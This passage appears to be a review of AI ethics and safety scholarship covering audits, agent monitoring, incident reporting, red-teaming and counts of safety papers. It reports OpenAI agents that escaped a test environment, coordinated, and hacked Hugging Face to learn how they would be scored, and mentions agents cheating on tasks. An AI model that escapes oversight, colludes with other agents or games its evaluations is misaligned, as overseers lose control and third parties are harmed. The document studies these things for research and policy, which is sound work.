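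These results support Casper and colleagues when the model or its developer may be dishonest, but much less in a standard bias audit. They also suggest that, in some cases, a company that won't open its model could let auditors make more queries instead. The evidence is limited because the first two tasks used more than 3,000 small classifiers rather than frontier models, the third used four open language models, and none involved finding a dangerous ability that a model rarely shows.

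### Keeping track of agents

An audit before release can't show what people will do with a model afterwards, such as connecting it to a bank account or a laboratory, or giving it a goal to pursue for weeks. A second FAccT paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), examined three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are being used. Alan Chan also led the 2023 FAccT paper on agentic systems and gradual loss of control.

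The first is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's messages or transactions that shows an AI is involved and perhaps which one. It could link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, user, tools and test results. If people complained that an agent was running a financial scam, a regulator could match the label on the payments to the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

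The second is real-time monitoring, in which the company running the agent checks the agent's actions as they happen and blocks those that break a rule. The company could also pause an agent that starts using a lot of computing power or making many copies of itself. This works only for problems that software can recognise immediately.

Activity logs, the third measure, are needed for problems that emerge slowly. If many companies let agents screen applicants, interview them and decide whom to hire, investigators might detect a bias only by comparing years of decisions across companies, which requires records.

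All three measures reduce privacy, and they reduce it more as agents do more. If an agent handles a person's shopping, post and medical appointments, its log is close to a diary of that person's life. A government or company could abuse these logs, and agents are easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies. Some business customers already pay for services that keep no logs or keep them only briefly, such as Google's, which deleted them after 72 hours. Monitoring without storage would protect these customers better, but investigators would have nothing to examine after an accident.

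Chan and colleagues suggested collecting more information only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators only as much detail as they need. For example, summary statistics may be enough to show how many agents work in finance, while access to a named person's log could require approval from an independent third party. US derivatives regulators already do something similar, collecting identifying details only from traders above a certain size.

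People can avoid the measures by running open models on their own computers. Chan and colleagues thought cloud companies could at least detect very large deployments, but this would give those companies more power and knowledge of their customers. They called for more research on the measures rather than immediate adoption.

Their list of risks includes help with biological weapons and society's dependence on agents that nobody can safely turn off, as well as biased hiring and automated price-fixing. The last two would be enough to justify identifiers and logs, but the case for having cloud companies monitor large deployments depends more on severe harm. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article by Kolt, still described visibility into agents as limited, although software can record its own actions in more detail than any human employee would.

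### What should companies report?

Companies know much more about their models than governments do. At AIES, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a system for sharing some of that knowledge. The AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports, but it left out near misses and dangers that a company had found in its own tests. The proposal sorts information by who should receive it:

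| Information | Examples | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, planned training runs, how customers use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents, near misses, signs of deception or power-seeking | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security, staff screening, occasions when these failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

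Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to join. If a company discovered that its model could help a novice make a controlled pathogen, it would tell the government, rival developers and approved biologists what the model could do and how testers found out. Only the government would learn which biological data the company had used in training.

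Companies have good reasons not to report, because a report could reveal trade secrets, damage their reputation or help someone sue them. A duty to disclose test results might also lead some companies to test less. Kolt and colleagues suggested anonymous reports to competitors, legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and penalties for those that mislead. Under a voluntary version, developers might pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they cooperate. None of these measures fully solves the problem that companies write their own reports, including those with the most to hide. Kolt and colleagues also left open when a company should report, which matters a great deal if a danger first appears during training.

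The proposal relies on severe risk more than the two FAccT papers do. It covers only frontier models, and its detailed examples are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its list of harms includes death, damage to infrastructure and environmental harm, but not discrimination. The same system could carry reports of discrimination if discrimination were added to the list. Other AIES 2024 papers took a broader approach. dblp lists one by Sven Cattell and colleagues on disclosing AI flaws "beyond security vulnerabilities", and another by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on regular transparency reports.

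President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not trigger mandatory reporting. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because it covers cybersecurity incidents and near misses.

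### Who should do the testing?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, an AIES paper, compared nine existing audit systems, nearly all American, to decide whether governments should test advanced AI themselves or leave it to private firms. They found that public bodies do more of the work where possible harm is severe and uncertain, where claims are hard to check, and where auditors see sensitive information. From this they derived three steps, which their case of cybersecurity at nuclear power plants illustrates:

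1. Ask how critical the audit is. An attack on a nuclear plant could be catastrophic for people outside the industry, and the auditor sees restricted information. The audit therefore needs someone independent of the plant's owner.
2. Ask who can do it efficiently. A few companies run most of the plants, so there aren't too many audits for a public body, and strong public interest makes it easier to fund one.
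3. Choose the auditor that fits. Public bodies collect the evidence together with the plant's own staff, and public bodies alone judge it.

By contrast, private firms test radio equipment and the government checks the firms, because there are many devices, a faulty one does little harm, and the tests are standard.

Stein and colleagues recommended dividing audits of advanced AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run sensitive tests that need access to a model's inner workings, such as tests of whether it can help make a biological weapon. Private auditors, overseen by government, could run standard benchmarks and check a company's management and most of its security.

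Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff. They took the number of public auditors in other industries and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. This gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the nuclear industry, which actually has only about 40 public auditors. Stein and colleagues called the estimates rough. Under their method, if AI companies' revenue doubled, the required staff would double too, even if the companies released no more models.

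Stein and colleagues' comparison also shows how governments audit, but not whether the audits work. Public auditors may dominate in nuclear power for historical or political reasons. Still, the steps in the argument are useful because they show where it depends on catastrophic risk. Stein and colleagues said the severity of AI's risks was uncertain and might turn out to be low. If it did, the first step would favour public auditors much less, and private firms could do most of the testing.

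### Approval before release

Someone has to decide what to do with the information an audit produces. Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence that it is safe. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies run trials before they can sell a drug. "An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (AIES 2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, examines this idea, and its title suggests a mixed verdict.

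The comparison with the FDA is attractive because approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the developer. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model has no power to delay it, whereas a regulator can withhold approval for lack of good evidence. The FDA also has the technical staff, with specialists making up more than 70% of its auditing teams, according to Stein and colleagues.

But a drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its abilities change when someone gives it new tools or trains it further. Approval before sale may also come too late if the danger is theft of the model or loss of control inside the company, since those dangers begin before the company sells anything.

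*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites Carpenter and Ezell, recommends that governments seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but lists several measures they should pursue first. A regulator could favor approval regulation without believing that AI might cause human extinction, since drugs that endanger only the people who take them already need approval. But the delay and expense are much easier to justify if a model could cause a catastrophe. For a model whose worst likely effect is biased advice, rules on particular uses might be enough.

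### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

The evidence for any approval decision would probably include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Biden's executive order mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, AIES 2024) examined whether red-teaming deserved this trust. It surveyed 104 research papers and covered six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

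The study found little agreement on what red-teaming is. Some companies looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others told testers to find anything "harmful". The findings also depended on who did the testing. Crowdworkers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task, so they tended to go for harms that were easy to produce. Experts had longer, and two of the companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. An exercise that relied on the public could therefore leave harder attacks untested.

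Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One company released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks, but others kept their results private, sometimes because publishing them would help attackers. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had fixed the problems its testers found.

Every exercise uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues noted that a company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend a delay, and outside testers have no power to impose one. They concluded that red-teaming is useful, but treating it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

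That no company held back a model is weaker evidence than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports, and a company that quietly abandoned a model might never publish one. Companies may also have fixed the problems well enough, but outsiders couldn't judge this because the companies hadn't said in advance what result would make them stop. The list of questions Feffer and colleagues propose for future exercises includes what result would make a company stop, who the testers are, what access they have and who is responsible for fixing what they find.

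The survey by Feffer and colleagues is more debatable. They separated "dissentive" risks, on which people disagree, from "consentive" risks that everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones, a balance they thought was wrong. But they classed requests for bomb-making instructions and for a plan to destroy humanity as dissentive, along with hate speech. Someone worried about catastrophe would care more about how many people a harm could kill than about whether people agree on it.

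The criticism of red-teaming applies as much to a test for racist jokes as to one for biological weapons, though a false sense of security is more dangerous in the second case. Later practitioners partly agreed. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that these efforts still concentrate on technical flaws in models, although red-teaming began as a way to question whole plans.

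### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Judging by their titles, most of the audits on FAccT's 2025 list are about bias and online platforms. They include studies of Meta's advertising, political content on X, and how chatbots treat speakers of different dialects. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues presented "Auditing the Audits", on New York's hiring law. "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", which Casper co-authored, is the clearest example of work assessing a catastrophic risk.

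At AIES 2025, William Agnew, Feffer and colleagues presented an audit of training data. According to the abstract, they reviewed hundreds of audio datasets, analysed nine closely, and found that the datasets were often biased against women and contained a lot of copyrighted work. Casper and colleagues wanted this kind of outside-the-box evidence, but auditors can't collect it for a frontier model if the developer keeps its training data secret. Access was less of a problem for "No One to Blame", an AIES 2026 paper that assessed OpenClaw, because that agent is open-source.

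Other researchers have asked for much more access than a typical bias audit needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors to examine a company's practices as well as its models, and to verify its safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". New York, California and the European Union now have laws that require audits or related assessments, according to Goyal and colleagues, and bills in the US Congress would require audits of frontier companies.

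Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions beforehand, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so for that model they lacked even the black-box access that Cen and Alur had called the minimum.

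## How much of the published work concerns extreme risk?

About 4% of the papers that AIES, FAccT and EAAMO published between 2020 and 2025 are mainly about AI safety, roughly the same share as at the big machine-learning conferences. This figure comes from a content analysis, which sorts texts into categories by fixed rules and counts them, and it is the closest available estimate of the share of papers on extreme risk. It is only an approximation, because "AI safety" covers a lot of research that has little to do with catastrophe, and some papers about catastrophe fall outside it. Four other analyses cover these conferences, but none of them counts papers on extreme risk directly either. Their figures could support answers from a few hundredths of one per cent to a quarter, depending on what the researchers counted.

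### Early counts of other things

The first two counts both appeared at FAccT in 2022, and AI ethics researchers made them to examine their own field.

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, examined how seriously the field took harm to marginalised people. They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 526 of the 535 papers that AIES and FAccT published from 2018 to 2021. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with an existing technology or specific people, and "abstract" if it relied on thought experiments, universal principles or mathematical definitions. Two people labelled 91% of the papers independently and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.91 to 0.93). They found that 52% of the papers were concrete and that 40% didn't mention any effect of AI on people or groups.

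The introduction gives threats from superintelligence as an example of the hypothetical questions that ethics can drift into, but the scheme has no label for them. It would count both a proof about a robot that ignores its off switch and a new formula for fairness as abstract. The concrete share at AIES fell from 51% in 2019 to 32% in 2020. The six Oxford and Cambridge governance papers from 2020 can't explain most of that fall, because AIES would have needed about 14 more concrete papers that year to match its 2019 share.

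In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted 224 FAccT papers and abstracts from the same four years by topic, allowing more than one topic per paper. Fairness applied to 69%, and transparency and accountability to 26% each. After reading a fifth of the papers, the researchers added a fourth topic, "long-term impact", which applied to 17% of the full set, or about 38 papers.

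The most common subject under the heading was trust and disinformation, so the figure is not a straightforward count of papers on long-term AI risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticised this ambiguity in "long-term" at AIES two years earlier.

Laufer and colleagues also sent 918 authors, reviewers and organisers a survey that asked which other values FAccT should address. Sixty people responded, and 36 of them answered this question. The 19 values they suggested included "safety" and "harm prevention", but we can't tell from either term whether anyone was thinking of catastrophe.

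### As common as at other conferences

Silva and Oduro studied a much larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences to test an argument from Black studies about whose harm counts as catastrophe. They used a language model to classify each paper's main focus as AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or general machine learning. After they removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, 2,182 safety papers remained. The yearly number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. In 2025 there were more safety papers than ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

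AIES, FAccT and EAAMO published 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, slightly more than their size would predict. They published 1,708 of all 69,290 papers (2.5%), so they would have had about 54 safety papers if these had been spread evenly. Silva and Oduro concluded that safety research "barely enters" these conferences, but the conferences publish few papers of any kind. The table shows the shares before and after the recent boom in safety research, calculated from Silva and Oduro's counts.

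| Years | Safety papers at AIES, FAccT and EAAMO | Safety papers at the other seven conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 36 of 1,249 (2.9%) | 864 of 47,881 (1.8%) |
| 2025 | 27 of 459 (5.9%) | 1,255 of 19,701 (6.4%) |
| All six years | 63 of 1,708 (3.7%) | 2,119 of 67,582 (3.1%) |

Up to 2024, safety made up a larger share of the programme at the ethics conferences than at the machine-learning and language conferences. The others caught up in 2025, leaving a gap of about two papers, which could easily be chance.

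Despite the even share, the three ethics conferences had about 23 ethics papers for every safety paper, compared with 1.3 at the other seven. A safety researcher at AIES is therefore heavily outnumbered by people working on fairness, privacy and accountability. At a machine-learning conference, most papers are about neither ethics nor safety.

These figures also don't show how reviewers treated safety papers, because nobody has published how many were submitted. A 3.7% share could come from many submissions that were mostly rejected, or from a few that were nearly all accepted.

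### Only 28 papers?

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety is still much broader than extreme risk. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 761 of the 2,182 papers. Red-teaming has 422 and alignment training has 398. Under their rules, even a study of a toy model counts as safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason.

They gave each paper one main subject. Four of the subjects are close to the dangers that people in AI safety talk about most:

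- Scheming and deception, in which a model misleads the people in charge of it: 14 papers.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities: 11 papers.
- Control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them: 2 papers.
- Biological risk: 1 paper.

These 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety papers and about one in 2,500 of all papers at the ten conferences. Silva and Oduro concluded that catastrophic risk is almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed work. They didn't break the 28 papers down by conference, so the number at AIES and FAccT is unknown.

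The figure of 28 is probably much too low a count of research relevant to catastrophe. A paper about training a model to refuse to help with a bioweapon could go under alignment training, and a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity could go under interpretability. Silva and Oduro's model could record a second subject for each paper, but the count of 28 uses only the first.

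Three other subjects are relevant. Scalable oversight (113 papers) is the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them at a task. Agent foundations (37 papers) is the theory of how goal-directed systems behave, and the third subject is policy and governance (21 papers). Adding these to the 28 gives 199 papers, or 9% of safety research. Some of the added papers surely have nothing to do with catastrophe, so 9% isn't a better estimate than 1.3%, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which subjects are counted.

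The error checks don't show whether the count of 28 control papers is accurate. A second language model agreed well with the first on which of seven broad groups each paper belonged to, with a kappa of 0.83. But the 28 papers are in the same group as 124 papers on safeguards, so this check would have missed any control paper that the first model mistook for a safeguards paper. If a fifth of the safeguards papers were really about control, the count of 28 would almost double.

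The count also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, where researchers on these subjects often publish. But even ten times as many papers would be only 0.4% of what the ten conferences published, so peer-reviewed papers mainly about these four dangers are rare.

### What counts as safety?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) defined safety far more broadly. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including AIES and FAccT, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 contained only ethics keywords, and 609 contained both.

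The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "loss of control", but also "testing", "validation", "explainability" and "honesty". An abstract on the validation of a bias audit would therefore contain a safety keyword, even if the paper was entirely about discrimination in hiring.

Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. Their model matched 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. It reclassified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Of these 4,317 papers, 1,882 count as safety under Roytburg and Miller's definition, compared with about 680 under Silva and Oduro's.

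The two studies seem to agree much more about AIES and FAccT. Silva and Oduro's model classified more than 95% of the matched papers from each as either ethics or safety, compared with 37% at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. But this only shows that both studies found the AIES and FAccT papers relevant to ethics or safety, and they could still disagree about which.

Each paper can be classed as safety or ethics but not both, and the choice is hardest at the ethics conferences, where many papers belong to both fields. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's AIES paper connects social media and surveillance to extinction, so either label would be reasonable. Casper and colleagues' FAccT paper on auditors' access to AI models could count as safety, or as one of the 111 papers that Silva and Oduro put under audit methods in their ethics class. Moving 20 such papers from ethics to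 safety would raise the safety share at the three ethics conferences from 3.7% to 4.9%.

How a few papers are labelled affects the results even more in the early years. Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers at all ten conferences in 2020. That year, AIES alone published six papers on the governance of advanced AI and a seventh, by Turner and colleagues, on a method for preventing side effects. If all seven were among the 34, this small ethics conference published at least a fifth of the year's safety papers. If the model classed most of them as ethics, it missed much of what AIES published on long-term risk.

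### Who writes with whom?

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of the links were between members of the same group. If authors had chosen partners without regard to group, about half of the links would have been. They also shuffled the group labels at random 1,000 times and confirmed that the difference was very unlikely to be chance.

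This figure excludes the 78% of the 20,690 authors who had only one paper in the collection. The remaining 4,564 were labelled by the keywords in their papers. Of these, 1,233 had only safety keywords, 1,003 had only ethics keywords, and 2,328, or 51%, had both.

The 83.1% seems to leave out this mixed half. Roytburg and Miller also reported that 73.5% of safety authors' links were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were with other ethics authors. For every 100 links between the groups, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links are within a group, which matches the 83.1%. The figures fit if mixed authors were left out of the calculation, or if each was somehow assigned to one side. On the first reading, the result describes a divide only between people who have stayed on their own side, which excludes half of the regular authors.

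Their warning that the connection between the fields depends on very few people is weaker than it looks. They found that 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author, but the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most networks of scientists have a few very well-connected people, and this one would depend on them even without a divide.

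Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. The figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15.0%. Ethics authors are hard to reach from anywhere in this network, including from other parts of ethics.

The labels had little testing. Roytburg and Miller had two people check 120 of the language model's decisions and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. That number is 111 divided by 120, so it appears to be the rate of agreement with no correction for chance. The check covered only whether a paper belonged in the study, not the keyword scores used to classify authors as safety or ethics authors.

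Co-authorship is an indirect measure of what a conference publishes. Carey published his paper on shutdown at AIES without an ethics co-author, and the Oxford and Cambridge researchers wrote many of their governance papers with one another.

### Do the two fields discuss each other?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. Their ethics group was 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they built the safety group of 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. The safety group is very broad and includes "Consistency Models", an OpenAI paper about a faster way to generate images.

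A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full text of all but 19 papers and gave each two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly a paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measured how far it brought the concerns of both into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high, which gave four "modes":

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
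|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A compartmentalized coexistence paper covers the concerns of both fields without discussing where they conflict. An example might be a paper on a method that makes a model both fair and robust. A critical bridging paper discusses the conflict and looks for common ground, as Prunkl and Whittlestone's does. A radical confrontation paper rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem.

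Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. The scores can't show whether this was deliberate, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. A study of why speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers would count as disengaged, even though loss of control isn't relevant to its topic.

A paper about extinction could also count as disengaged, because GPT-6 Luna was instructed not to treat sharing a topic with the other field as engagement. Carey's paper is plainly safety research, but it appeared at AIES and doesn't discuss AI safety as a field, so it would probably be among the 95.4%. That figure therefore can't be used as the share of papers that ignore extreme risk.

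The model classified 75% of the ethics papers as never referring to AI safety as a field, and 60% of the safety papers as never referring to AI ethics. The other 25% of the ethics papers is the highest available estimate of attention to safety at AIES and FAccT, but most of these papers only mention it in passing. About 5.5% of them confront the safety field, and 4.8% try to connect the two fields.

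Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, a difference too large to put down to chance. But AIES and FAccT had only 26 such papers in eight years, about three a year, so open hostility to AI safety is a very small part of what the two conferences publish.

The papers were hard to score consistently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 themselves: the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62 and left 163 papers in the rare modes. The higher figures aren't an independent check, because the researchers had already seen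 the model's reasons.

A sample of 100 is also small relative to the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. If the model had wrongly classified 2% of these papers as disengaged, about 67 more papers would belong in the rare modes, an increase of 40%. Most papers would still not discuss the other field, but confrontation might no longer be slightly more common than bridging at AIES and FAccT, where the current counts are 26 and 21 papers.

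A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then recorded which risks and remedies the 163 papers discussed and what position they took on each. About a third of the papers, 55, discussed catastrophe or how people frame it. Across all subjects, the model recorded 1,254 positions, of which 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% endorsed it with conditions, and only 1.4% rejected it. This suggests that even papers about the divide seldom dismiss a particular danger outright, but nobody checked these labels independently.

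The two fields may also be using more similar language. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers' abstracts have become more similar to the average ethics abstract. They cautioned that AI writing tools could be making all abstracts more alike.

### Are the words for catastrophe missing from ethics papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also wrote, based on word frequencies in titles and abstracts, that only the safety papers use words for the catastrophic risks of AI. Taken literally, this is wrong, because two AIES papers from 2022 have such words in their titles: Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper on AI as an "existential risk factor", and H. R. Schopmans's "From Coded Bias to Existential Threat", about how experts frame AI governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Schopmans's paper.

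Their later results are also evidence against the claim. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 14 discussed catastrophe or its framing. Only six of the 32 came from the safety group, so at least eight of the 14 must have appeared at AIES or FAccT.

A weaker version of the claim is probably true. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for words that are exclusive or almost exclusive to one group, and words like "catastrophic" are no doubt far more common in safety papers. But the difference between "almost never" and "never" matters when the question is whether a conference has accepted any work on a subject.

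They similarly claimed that only safety researchers imagine the world after artificial general intelligence arrives. But AIES 2020 included a role-playing game by Avin and colleagues in which players live through the arrival of such systems. It also included a paper that, according to Silva and Oduro, uses Indigenous ideas about knowledge to discuss how to control artificial general intelligence.

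Part of the difference between the safety and ethics vocabularies may depend on where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put papers that fit both groups. Their list of safety organisations includes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose researchers wrote several of the AIES governance papers. These papers qualify as safety because of their authors' employers and as ethics because of the conference. Once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had removed duplicates, each paper could appear in only one group.

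## What objections have ethics researchers raised, and what are the replies?

Researchers in AI ethics have raised at least five objections to work on catastrophic risk. They say this work credits AI with abilities it doesn't have, relies on an idea of general intelligence that hides political choices, suits the companies building AI, draws attention away from people AI already harms, and treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. FAccT and AIES have published papers related to the first three objections, while the main statements of the last two appeared elsewhere. These published arguments show what some researchers think, but not how reviewers judged any paper.

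### Does AI have to work to be dangerous?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., FAccT 2022) argues that people who worry about AI, including ethics researchers, too often assume that it works, when many systems in use do not. Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had taken English exams for someone else, and classed 97% of the tests as invalid or questionable. The government began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to check the results. The voice recognition system would still have been faulty if it had been equally inaccurate for every nationality.

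Raji and colleagues used Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised abilities in order to warn about the technology. They saw a similar assumption in fairness research, where auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from each protected group but rarely whether it can tell who would be good at the job. They also saw it in fears of losing control of AI, which they called "extremely premature". For AI to be dangerous because it works too well, they wrote, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all". In their view, people with these fears assume the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing the objective.

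"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws on 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021, selected from a database of more than 800 partly because the technology had failed. The incidents illustrate the many ways AI can fail, from attempting impossible tasks to being sold with misleading claims, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI succeeds.

The obvious reply is that a system can fail to do what its makers want and still be very good at something else. In Carey's AIES paper, a robot ignores orders to stop because of a typing error in its code. The robot is faulty by any normal standard, and it is dangerous because the rest of it works. Loss of control therefore requires AI that is capable, but not AI that reliably follows instructions.

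In 2022 this reply rested mostly on theory and small experiments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much better test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents made contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. They also found that OpenAI had mistakenly given many agents impossible tasks. The agents had the skill to break into another company's servers, but they were also unreliable, since nobody had asked them to do it. Two of the three outside investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

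California sued OpenAI in November. The state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and carry out cyberattacks (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

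After this attack, it is hard to call worries about loss of control extremely premature. But the attack lasted only days, and it doesn't show that AI agents could hold on to power against people determined to stop them. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which implies that it was less serious than what it warns of.

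The rest of the FAccT paper has aged better. Raji and colleagues wanted regulators to treat defective AI like any other defective product. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against misleading claims without proving intent to deceive. California is taking a similar approach by suing OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

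The FAccT paper counts missing safety features as one type of failure, as in a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand. OpenAI's testing seems to fit this description, since NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

Safety researchers have also taken up the idea of functionality. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a taxonomy of functionality failures, apparently the one from the FAccT paper, in its section on malfunctions. The 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions.

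None of this helps the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud. A frontier agent's skill is no evidence that a welfare office's fraud detector works, and many people are more likely to have their lives upended by the detector than by the agent.

### What is general intelligence, and who decides?

Warnings about extinction often involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argued at AIES that better measurement can't settle the disagreement. "Intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, like "health", because people use it both to describe something and to judge what is good. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, and many definitions leave that decision unstated. The table shows four of these choices.

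| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework: also things people value for other reasons |
| Does AGI need a body? | "Levels of AGI": no | Apple founder Steve Wozniak: it should be able to make coffee in an average American home |
| What should it match? | Many tests: an individual person | Nick Bostrom: possibly all of humanity's combined ability |
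| Does intelligence include judging goals? | What Stuart Russell calls the "standard model": no, only achieving them | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues: it could |

Whether AGI has arrived can depend on the test used. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million in several months. A program that traded shares well enough could pass that test but fail Steve Wozniak's, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Two people who both forecast AGI by 2030 may therefore be predicting different things.

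Even definitions that start out neutral end up favoring one side. "Levels of AGI" is meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best for assessing risk, and a scale for risk depends on whether its designers worry more about extinction or about existing harm.

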